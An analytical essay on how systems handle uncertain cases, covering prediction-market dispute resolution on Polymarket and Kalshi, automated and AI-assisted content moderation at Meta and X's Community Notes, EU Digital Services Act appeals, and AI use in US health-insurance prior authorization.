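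Polymarket, a large exchange that settles its bets on a blockchain, leaves most of its resolutions to an outside system called UMA. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the process. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, money they forfeit if the proposal proves wrong. Others then have a fixed period to object, and they must also put up money to do so. If nobody objects, the proposal becomes final without further checks. On Polymarket, a first objection normally leads to a new proposal, and a second sends the question to holders of UMA's digital tokens, who vote in proportion to their stakes.

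The voters can choose Yes, No, "50/50" or "Too early". "50/50" splits the payout equally, with 50 cents to each side. "Too early" means that the event has not yet played out, so the decision is postponed and the market stays open.

In most markets, the proposed outcome becomes final because nobody disputes it. When Wen and colleagues collected Polymarket's records in October 2025, traders had disputed 558 of 140,582 events, or about one in 250. So few disputes make the system cheap to run, but they don't show that the other outcomes were right, because a wrong proposal also becomes final if nobody notices it in time.

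In 2025 a Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30. In June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. Trading on the question exceeded $200 million. Users proposed both Yes and No as the answer, other users disputed both proposals, and UMA's token holders voted No. Losing traders complained that too few people controlled the vote and that some of them might have had bets of their own. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation.

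The market would resolve to Yes only if a consensus of credible news reports confirmed that Zelensky had worn a suit. At the start of July, Polymarket told traders that no such consensus existed. This could have meant either that reporters agreed he had not worn a suit or that they disagreed with one another, and both led to No. The outcome therefore looked like a finding that he had not worn a suit, although it was based on the lack of agreement that he had.

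The dispute arose because the question left the word "suit" undefined, and annulment is the better remedy for a defective question. Defenders of the result can say that the Yes side had the burden of proof and failed to meet it, like the owners of the *Popi M*. This is a fair reading of a rule that requires a consensus for Yes, but no evidence was missing, since everybody had seen the photographs. The 50/50 answer was available, though it would have been generous to Yes buyers. If Yes was trading at $0.05 by then, for example, an equal split would have paid anyone who bought at that price ten times their money.

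### Can careful drafting prevent disputes?

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could decide disputed markets in place of the voters. They used 259 markets that traders had disputed and that had since resolved. Five models searched the web and applied Polymarket's rules to determine each outcome, with instructions to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's outcome in 232 markets, or 89.58 percent. Qwen Max matched it in 89.19 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03 percent, and two versions of GPT-4o in 78.38 and 71.43 percent.

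The scores measure agreement with UMA, not correctness, so a model gained a point for repeating a mistaken vote and lost one for correcting it. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA in 27 markets. These would be the most interesting to examine, but Wen and colleagues do not say which side had the better argument.

Telling a model to ignore later information is a weak safeguard when its search results may include news of the outcome. The paper also omits how many of the markets ended in No. If 80 percent did, a program that always answered No would have scored 80 percent. The paper's typical dispute history runs from a proposal to one dispute, a second proposal and a resolution, which suggests that some of these markets never reached a vote. The figures support using a model for an inexpensive first opinion in a dispute, but they are much weaker support for letting it replace the vote.

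In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether four models could predict disputes. They gave the models only the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, along with twelve worked examples. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57 percent of the time and identified only a third of the disputed markets. DeepSeek was right 54 percent of the time, Qwen 47 percent and GPT-4o 40 percent.

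Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules does not seem to be decisive in causing disputes. They attribute disputes mainly to what happens after the rules are written, such as conflicting reports, changing facts or late official confirmation. If so, drafting the rules carefully would do little to prevent them.

The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. With more than a thousand markets, GPT-4o's 40 percent accuracy is too far below one half to be chance. Reversing all its answers would have given 60 percent, better than any of the four models achieved. So the text of the rules contains some information about future disputes, though not much, and these models used it poorly with this prompt. The experiment also measured only whether anybody objected. A well-drafted rule might fail to prevent an objection but still let the voters settle it quickly.

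Careful drafting can define a question's terms and provide for events that nobody foresaw. Defining "suit" as a jacket and trousers made from the same cloth would probably have settled the Zelensky market. As Metaculus points out, a question is safe from annulment only if its criteria cover every possible outcome, and most questions can't do that. The platform therefore advises question writers to specify what happens if an assumption fails. A rule such as "if no official result appears by March 1, both sides get their money back" works whether the cause is a flood, a coup or a broken website. Given how badly the models predicted disputes, a designer should probably spend less effort on guessing what will go wrong and more on writing a fallback rule like this one.

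### Khamenei's death and Kalshi's clause

Kalshi, a CFTC-registered exchange in New York, had such a sentence in its rules covering the exact event that occurred, but its customers still sued.

In January 2026 Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with contracts for several deadlines, the earliest being March 1. According to the summary on the trading page, a contract would resolve to Yes if Iran's leader left office before its deadline. But under the contract's rules, if he left solely because he had died, Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death.

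On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Khamenei died that day. American and Iranian authorities both confirmed his death. He had clearly ceased to be Supreme Leader before March 1, so the evidence fully justified a Yes. Kalshi's rule prevented that ruling, and no further evidence could have changed the result.

An exchange has good reasons for a rule like this, because if a contract pays out on a death, somebody can profit by causing it or by knowing in advance about an attack. Kalshi said that it does not offer markets that settle on death. With last-price settlement, the death itself should add nothing to a contract's value.

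The difference was large for people holding Yes. Risch and Gliksman (2026) list their own trades in *Class Action Complaint*. Adam Risch bought 584 Yes contracts ten days before the attack, some at $0.28 and some at $0.10, and 781 more at $0.06 on the day of the attack. He spent about $160 including fees, and a Yes ruling would have paid him $1,365. Yonatan Gliksman made his last purchase at 2:51 p.m. Eastern time on February 28, at about $0.064 per contract, and Kalshi paused trading eight minutes later.

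According to the complaint, reports of Khamenei's death were already circulating widely, yet a contract on his leaving office by the next day cost about six cents. Some sellers may have doubted the reports. Others had probably read the clause, in which case buyers who didn't know about it were trading against people who did.

Kalshi closed the market that night and announced a settlement that combined two of the methods. People who had bought before the death received the last price before it. Those who had bought afterward at a higher price got back what they had paid, and Kalshi refunded everybody's fees. Chief executive Tarek Mansour said that the company had covered all net losses and that "No trader lost money on this market." Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that some traders posted receipts they said showed losses. A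 Kalshi employee replied that the refunds had arrived as separate credits and that the company had fully compensated everyone with a loss.

Two days after the attack, Kalshi filed an amendment to Rule 6.3 of its rulebook with the CFTC. It applies last-price settlement whenever the person a contract is mainly about dies before the contract expires. It also lets Kalshi halt trading if it reasonably believes that the person has died or is about to, and lets a committee set a fair value if necessary. Kalshi described the amendment as a clarification of existing practice.

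Risch and Gliksman filed their class action in federal court in California on March 5, on behalf of everyone in the United States who held Yes when trading stopped. They allege breach of contract, fraud, negligent misrepresentation and violations of California consumer law. They argue that the summary was unqualified and that, with an American fleet nearby, death was the most foreseeable way for an 85-year-old autocrat to leave office. They also object that Kalshi promoted the market while news of the death was spreading, in a social media post that put the odds of his departure at 68 percent. They believe that Kalshi added a prominent warning about the clause only after the attack had begun. No court had tested these allegations when they were written.

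Mansour responded that the clause was in Kalshi's published rules from the start and that the company never changed them. Breen adds that the clause also appears in the contract terms Kalshi had filed with the CFTC. Kalshi seems to be right about this, and the complaint mostly argues that traders could not easily find the clause, rather than that it did not exist.

The traders have the better argument about the summary, because a one-line summary that omits the exception for the most likely event will mislead people. Kalshi came close to admitting this when it told customers that many of them "did not have a full understanding of the rules". Whether this entitles the traders to a dollar per contract is a separate legal question. Kalshi meant its refunds to return buyers to where they had started, whereas the lawsuit is for what they would have won.

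Last-price settlement also required knowing the time of death, because trading continued for hours while reports spread, and prices before and after the death could differ a lot. Risch and Gliksman complain that Kalshi never explained which moment it had used. A well-known trader called Domer proposed unwinding every trade made between the first attack and the pause. That would have avoided the question of when he died, but it would also have canceled honest trades along with the confused ones.

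Other exchanges had worded similar contracts differently, so Khamenei's death led to different results. Gemini had asked whether he would remain Supreme Leader through March 31 or later dates, and resolved those contracts as No. PredictIt had asked whether he would leave or otherwise vacate the office by May 1, and resolved that contract as Yes. Polymarket's market on whether he would be out by February 28 had no death clause, but it also relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Traders argued over whether the reports published before midnight amounted to a consensus, and the question went into dispute. Kalshi's clause had made that evidence irrelevant to its own market.

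### What US rules require

US regulation gives exchanges considerable freedom over their contracts. An exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without a CFTC review, as the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains.

The choice between a refund, an equal split and the last price still appears to rest with each exchange. The rules that the CFTC issued or proposed in late 2026 mainly concern other matters. A final rule of November 23 on data reporting, which takes effect on January 29, 2027, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) describes a proposal and another final rule. The proposal, of December 3, would restrict advertising, undisclosed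 influencer promotions, "risk-free" bonuses and paying by credit card. The final rule, of December 4, takes effect 60 days after its official publication and sets out how the CFTC will judge whether contracts on sensitive subjects such as war, assassination and gaming are contrary to the public interest.

The December 4 rule may indirectly influence that choice. Under the rule, a contract involves war or assassination only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. A market that pays Yes when a foreign leader dies in an air strike might meet that description. An exchange that excludes death from its payouts can better argue that its market does not, so American exchanges have a regulatory reason to keep clauses like Kalshi's.

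PTG (2026), a trading-industry group, welcomed the June proposal for this rule partly because it reflected the principle that settlement should rest on objective, verifiable data. That principle is a good guide to choosing a source, but an exchange that follows it still needs a rule for cases where the data do not appear, or where they are clear but the exchange's own contract forbids it to act on them.

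## Passing the case to a person: how content moderation does it

Social media platforms receive far more posts than people could check, so software decides the clear cases and passes many of the doubtful ones to human moderators. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and similar items in the European Union in the first half of 2025, and software made 19.3 million of those removals on its own, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). While a case is in doubt, the platform must decide who can see the post, though it has no stakes to refund as a prediction market does.

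### One comment, two cut-offs

Suppose a man posts a photograph of his new garden fence on Facebook, and his neighbor comments, "I'm going to kill you for this", followed by a laughing face. A classifier, a program trained on earlier moderation decisions, scores how likely the comment is to break the rule against threats. Codemia's *Content Moderation and Safety*, a teaching page for software engineers, gives an example in which the software removes anything that scores above 0.95, leaves up anything below 0.30, and sends the rest to a queue for human review. The neighbor's comment scores 0.55, so it joins the queue.

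The software declines to rule only on posts that score between the two cut-offs. Moving the cut-offs closer together saves reviewers' time, but lowering the upper one removes more harmless jokes, and raising the lower one leaves up more real threats that no reviewer sees.

At Meta, one model predicts whether content breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers, according to *How enforcement technology works* (Meta, 2022). Xu recommends a similar separation between proposing a verdict and issuing it. This separation lets a platform change its cut-offs without retraining the model.

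### Visible or hidden in the meantime

While a comment waits for a moderator, the platform must either show or hide it by default. If the moderator opens it three days later, most of its potential readers have already seen it or missed it, and the ruling changes little.

Leaving a post up is defensible when the likely harm is small or the author would lose a lot by waiting. The neighbor's joke does no damage if it stays up until Thursday, while a photograph of a demonstration may be worthless if it appears a week late. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the professional association for moderation staff, lists news outlets, politicians, celebrities and major brands among the accounts for which platforms may require a higher standard of review before imposing a penalty. Such protection caused serious harm on Facebook in 2019, when a Brazilian football star posted intimate pictures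 of a woman without her consent. Ordinary moderators could not remove a protected account's posts, so the pictures stayed up for more than a day and tens of millions of people saw them.

Hiding a post is defensible when each view does harm that removing it later can't undo, as with suspected child abuse images, or when the author loses little by waiting. Meta holds advertisements for 24 hours before distributing them, according to its report on disinfocode.eu, the website of the EU's code on disinformation. A day's delay does little harm to an honest advertiser, while a fraudulent advertisement could cost someone their savings. The same delay would be much harder to justify for a candidate's post on the eve of an election, because it would amount to removing the post.

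Platforms can also demote a post, leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. In the first half of 2025, Facebook's software demoted 284,781 items in the EU as violent or graphic, although Meta says demotion does not indicate a violation. Users complained about 47,845 of these demotions, and Meta lifted 28,143 of them. Demotion divides the loss between author and audience, a little like the equal split on a prediction market. That makes it a reasonable default for a post awaiting review, provided the platform tells the author and somebody eventually makes a decision.

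Meta (2024) says it first reviews the posts that are most harmful, spreading fastest and most likely to break its rules. This order is sensible, but it means the default lasts longest for mild posts with few readers, like the neighbor's joke.

### How Meta tests a cut-off

Meta's public documents describe how it tests its software but not the cut-offs it uses. Before launching a new tool, the company runs it without letting it act on any posts and records what it would have done. Human reviewers then check those decisions against current content, since a tool that did well on last year's posts may fail on newer slang. After launch, Meta monitors how many posts the tool acts on, how many of their authors appeal and how many appeals succeed. If the figures look abnormal, engineers may send a sample of recent decisions to human reviewers or retire the tool.

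Authors' appeals reveal only wrongful removals. If the software wrongly leaves up a threat, the threat's author has no reason to appeal. To measure such misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material.

### Demanding more confidence

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing content. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post. He acknowledged that Meta would catch less of the harmful material as a result. The company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten of those removals were mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

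Meta raised its thresholds, required several layers of review for some removals, and switched off tools that made too many mistakes. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a total reduction of more than 75 percent.

A platform can halve its mistaken removals by halving all its removals, without becoming any more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct on Facebook and Instagram fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and those for bullying from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Some of the drop in takedown errors may therefore have come from removing less content.

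Precision, the share of removals that were correct, separates the two effects. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it by having people relabel samples of removed content, with a third person settling any disagreement between two reviewers. Subtracting precision from 100 percent gives the selective risk of removals, which does not count threats that the software wrongly left up.

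Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide accuracy figures, which were more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the averages at around 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram by the end of June 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implied 80 to 90 percent. The comparison is rough because that estimate left out large-scale spam attacks, but it suggests a modest worldwide gain in accuracy, not a drop in mistakes close to the 75 percent reduction in the United States.

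Meta also points out that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. The figure is small mainly because most posts are harmless and nobody tries to remove them. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts the totals for the third quarter of 2025 at more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

The harm from the higher thresholds is harder to establish. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Violent and graphic content reached 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but by then Meta had changed how it trains the reviewers who label the samples,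 and it attributed the latest rise to world events. The higher thresholds may have contributed to these increases, but the figures don't measure by how much.

SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, adds that Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement in January 2025. If a platform stops treating an insult as hate speech, the measured prevalence of hate speech falls even though people see the same insults. Meta probably reduced wrongful removals, but its stable prevalence figures are weak evidence that the changes did users little harm.

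### When the second reviewer is also a machine

Human moderators now see fewer of the doubtful cases. In early 2025, Meta was already using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. In March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announced "AI-first enforcement" wherever the new systems consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests. People would still write the rules, evaluate the models and make high-impact decisions, such as the final decision on an appeal against losing an account. On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would cut back on the outside firms that supply moderators.

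Meta has replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models and plans to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March to roughly 5,900 in its August filings.

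Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. But employees told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users have more trouble getting mistakes corrected, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian passage in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

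Both accounts could be right, because a model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make more on ambiguous cases. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 70 on routine posts and 30 on ambiguous ones. A model that makes 42 mistakes on the routine posts and 45 on the ambiguous ones makes 13 percent fewer overall but 50 percent more on the ambiguous posts, which are the reason for having a queue. Meta should publish the comparison for those posts separately. The employees' testimony can't replace it, since a few anonymous insiders at a company that is cutting jobs may not be representative.

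Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If people decide fewer appeals, the models will have fewer examples from which to learn about new slang or events. Automated mistakes can also multiply quickly. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

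### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows platforms to remove posts automatically but gives users a way to challenge the result. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the author why and whether software made the decision. Article 20 requires larger platforms to accept free complaints for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how those complaints are decided, and the platform can't leave the decisions to software alone. Platforms must also publish figures on their automated moderation under Article 15, including indicators of its error rate.

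A complaint under the DSA can therefore bring in a person even when the software's confidence was high. But the safeguard depends on users complaining, and Facebook received about one complaint for every ten removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta's report for that period shows large differences between rules.

| Reason for removal | Removals | Removed by software | Complaints | Restorations per 100 complaints |
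|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,031 | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,344 | 55 |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,216 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,166 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,055 | 16 |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35 |

Facebook's software made few of the removals for threats and bullying, where context matters most, on its own. It made nearly all of the removals for nudity, and more than half of the complaints about those succeeded. People with a good case are more likely to complain, so this success rate is not the error rate for all nudity removals. It is also approximate, because some restorations relate to complaints from an earlier period.

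People who complained that Meta had left a reported post up fared much worse, winning about 10 percent of 1.9 million complaints. Many of them may have reported posts they merely disliked, but the success rate would also be low if reviewers were reluctant to depart from the default of leaving posts up.

Meta also publishes how often it later restores content that its software removed. On Facebook, the rate was 6.0 percent for Romanian, 10.7 percent for English and 23.1 percent for Italian. Italian speakers may appeal more often, so a higher rate doesn't prove that the software is less accurate in that language. Still, a platform with one cut-off for all languages should investigate a gap that large.

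Half of all complaints on Facebook and Instagram received a decision within 0.9 hours. For notices reporting illegal content on Facebook, all of which Meta says it reviews manually, the median was 9.2 hours. Facebook alone handled about 33,000 complaints a day about removed posts and closed accounts. Quick answers are good for users, but these figures raise the question of how closely anyone looks at a typical complaint, which the DSA's requirement of staff supervision doesn't settle.

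More recent totals also show frequent reversals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. In *DSA appeals do they work*, Maynard finds that platforms overturned about four in ten of the decisions users challenged in the second half of 2025. He warns, however, that the companies report their own figures and define complaints differently.

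### When the platform sends no evidence

A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent body under Article 21. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The Centre often can't see the post or account it is supposed to judge, because platforms don't send it.

If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre issues a "default decision" in the user's favor. More than 7,300 disputes ended this way between April 2025 and March 2026, according to The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. The Centre received more than 14,000 disputes about suspended accounts but had enough material for a full review in fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of its more than 4,600 eligible cases.

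Ruling against a party that withholds evidence is a sensible default, since the user of a suspended account may have no copy of what was in it. But it puts little pressure on the platforms here, because the DSA does not make the Centre's decisions binding. A platform that ignores the process owes a fee but can keep the account closed. The 7,300 wins also do not show that the platforms made 7,300 mistakes, so an error rate calculated from the Centre's decisions should exclude those wins.

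### A system that usually declines

Community Notes, on the social network X, declines to rule far more often than it rules. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears publicly with the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

X publishes the code. At its core is a formula that predicts each rating, where "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0:

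predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The program chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. It estimates viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without any labels for left or right. If a note is popular only with one camp, the last term accounts for its popularity and its helpfulness score stays low. The usual threshold for showing a note is a helpfulness score of 0.40.

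Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.2.

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Overall average | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 | Yes |

For Note A, the midpoint between the two camps is 0.5, and subtracting the baseline leaves 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.55 for Note B. Note A would have scored higher on a simple average, because the larger camp likes it more. The real calculation also pulls scores toward zero, which makes it harder for a note with few ratings to reach the threshold.

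A note with a low enough score gets the label "not helpful". The others stay at "needs more ratings", whether nobody has read them or hundreds of raters disagree about them.

### Is the caution worth its cost?

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025. More than 90 percent never appeared publicly. Raters voted some of these down, but most never received a decision either way. Published notes took an average of 14 days to appear in 2025, down from more than 100 in 2022. A few very late notes can inflate an average, so a typical note appears sooner. According to a company statement reproduced in Code3's *Content Moderation Policy Overview* (2025), X has a version called Lightning Notes that can finish the process in under 20 minutes, but that is not the usual time.

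The wait for agreement matters because posts spread early. Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski (2025) compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 percent. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12 percent, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, looked directly for over-abstention by collecting 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X was not showing a note to all users on 209 of them (74 percent). The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, so the figure doesn't apply to notes in general, but it shows that the threshold holds back some correct notes on important subjects.

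Defenders reply that many unpublished notes should stay unpublished. Some notes dispute an opinion or duplicate another note, and one automated account in the Institute's data had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams, about 3 percent of which were published. Defenders also cite Allen and colleagues (2024), who checked 205 public notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97.5 percent entirely accurate. A looser threshold would let more notes through, but probably also more wrong or partisan ones, and readers who noticed a few of those might stop believing the rest.

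This is a good defense of the agreement rule but a weaker one of the delay. For example, X could keep the threshold and ask more raters from both camps to look at a fast-spreading post. It could also test a slightly lower threshold on a random share of posts and have outside experts grade the additional notes, to measure how much the current threshold improves accuracy.

The harm from declining to rule also depends on what else protects readers. Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in early 2025, as it ended its fact-checking program there. A note does not reduce a post's distribution on Meta's platforms, as a fact-checker's "false" rating had. If raters cannot agree about an American post, it carries no note and keeps its full audience. In the EU, where fact-checking continued, Facebook demoted almost nine million items in the first half of 2025 because of fact-checkers'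 ratings, and it lifted 9,303 of those demotions after 207,579 complaints.

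## Treating approval and denial differently: how claims and benefits systems do it

Moderation software usually has two cut-offs, one for removing a post and one for leaving it up. Many health insurers give their software only one, for approval. The software can approve a request by itself but declines to rule on any other, which a clinician must then review. Some public agencies have done the reverse and let software rule against people who had not sent in a document.

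### Paid, denied or pended

Suppose a doctor gives a patient a steroid injection for back pain and sends her insurer a claim for $900. The insurer's software first checks the form. If the patient's membership number is missing, the software rejects the claim, and the insurer treats it as if it had never arrived, which is a form of annulment. The doctor can correct the form and send it again, but can't appeal, because the insurer hasn't made a decision.

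Next, the software checks whether the patient had coverage that day, whether her policy includes the injection, and whether the diagnosis fits the treatment. It pays most claims at once and denies some, such as those where coverage had ended. It "pends" the rest, meaning the insurer holds them open without a decision.

A pended claim may be waiting for the doctor's notes (postponement) or for one of the insurer's employees to review it (escalation). The doctor sees "pended" in both cases but needs to act only in the first. A useful notice therefore names the missing document and who has to supply it.

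If the patient has already had the injection, pending the claim mainly delays the doctor's $900 payment. But insurers often require prior authorization, which means that they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Pending that request leaves the patient in pain while waiting for the injection.

### How a request for documents stops the clock

American prompt-payment laws limit how long an insurer can hold a claim, but the strictest deadlines usually apply only to a "clean claim". Medicare, the federal health program for older and disabled people, must pay 95 percent of clean claims within 30 days and owes interest on late ones. The Medicare statute defines a clean claim as one with no "defect or impropriety", including missing documents. New York gives insurers 30 days for electronic claims and 45 for paper ones, and charges at least 12 percent annual interest on late payments.

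Under US Department of Labor rules, an employer's health plan has 30 days to decide a claim for treatment the patient has already received, and it can extend this once by 15 days. If it needs the extension because information is missing, it must tell the claimant what to send. The clock stops when the plan sends that notice and restarts when the claimant responds, which she has at least 45 days to do.

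Suppose the plan asks for the doctor's notes on day 25 and the patient responds on day 60. The clock pauses while the plan waits, so it still has 20 of its 45 days left and must decide by day 80. If she never responds, the plan can decide on the documents it has, and it will probably deny her claim. Silence can lead to a denial here too, but the plan must first send a notice that names the missing document, and she has at least 180 days to appeal after a denial. An insurer can also abuse the pause by requesting documents it does not need.

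### Why software may approve but not deny

A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, some of which it may recover in a later audit, but a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, and few patients contest one. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits, denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12 percent of the denials, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded.

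Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 900 of them valid. Its software approves 850, ten of them wrongly, and is unsure about or would deny the other 150, of which 60 are valid. If the software denied all 150 and 12 percent of patients appealed, about seven of the 60 patients with valid requests would appeal and 53 would not. If clinicians instead spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 150, they would need 25 hours and could approve most of the 60.

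The insurer pays for those 25 hours and for the ten mistaken approvals, which nobody reviews, and passes the cost on through premiums. The 150 patients also wait longer than they would for an automatic answer. That seems a good trade in this example, but it would be a worse one if nearly all 150 requests were invalid, or if the clinicians' backlog made patients with valid requests wait for weeks. The benefit also depends on whether the clinicians actually examine the files.

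### The state laws

California put this distinction between approval and denial into law with *California SB 1120* (2024), which took effect on January 1, 2025. In *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that AI models can be far more accurate than people, but warned that they often learn from biased data and that their reasoning can be impossible to follow. Supporters quoted by the California State Senate argued that an algorithm does not have complete information about a patient's medical history.

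California's SB 1120 requires a licensed physician or another qualified professional, not software, to make any decision to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, according to PlainStamp's *California SB 1120*. Insurers must also consider the patient's own history and may not rely only on data about groups of patients. The law appears to apply to reviews before, during and after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

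Because the rule includes the word "delay," postponing care counts as a decision against the patient. Software that puts a request on hold because an injection may be unnecessary has delayed the injection, even though it has denied nothing. The rule covers only medical necessity, so an insurer's software can still deny a claim because the patient's coverage had lapsed or the doctor had already billed for the same visit.

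Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Nebraska bars insurers from using an algorithm as the *sole* basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas forbids using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, and Maryland passed a law similar to California's. An insurer whose doctor agrees with the software's recommendation probably complies in Nebraska, but may find it harder to show compliance in Texas. State laws generally do not cover Medicare, or the many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance.

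### Medicare's trial of paid reviewers

Medicare began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in January 2026. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected treatments in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history. The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considers them prone to waste or fraud.

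One technology company handles the requests in each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Model RFA*, doctors may choose whether to submit a request, but if they do not, the company reviews their claim before Medicare pays it. A request normally ends in a "provisional affirmation" or a "non-affirmation", the Congressional Record's (2026) terms for Medicare's prior authorization decisions. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that a human clinician must review every denial.

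Critics object mainly to how the companies earn their money. According to CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a payment for each non-affirmation that isn't overturned on resubmission or appeal. The payment depends on what Medicare usually spends on the treatment.

Suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands. If it refuses 100 requests, and doctors and patients appeal and win as often as in Medicare Advantage, it loses about ten appeals and collects $9,000. If it approves all 100, it collects nothing. Low scores for quality reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, so even with the lowest score the company would collect $8,100.

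CMS replies that the companies' incentive is to get each decision right the first time. The agency says it will monitor denials and can reduce a company's payments or remove it from the trial (DLA Piper, 2026). Doctors can also resubmit a refused request with better documents, which is easier than appealing, so the true share of overturned refusals may be higher than in the example. Still, the clinician who is supposed to protect the patient works for a company that earns money when it refuses a request. A fixed fee per review would remove that conflict, and Hanson notes that Medicare pays its regular claims contractors for the cost of their reviews.

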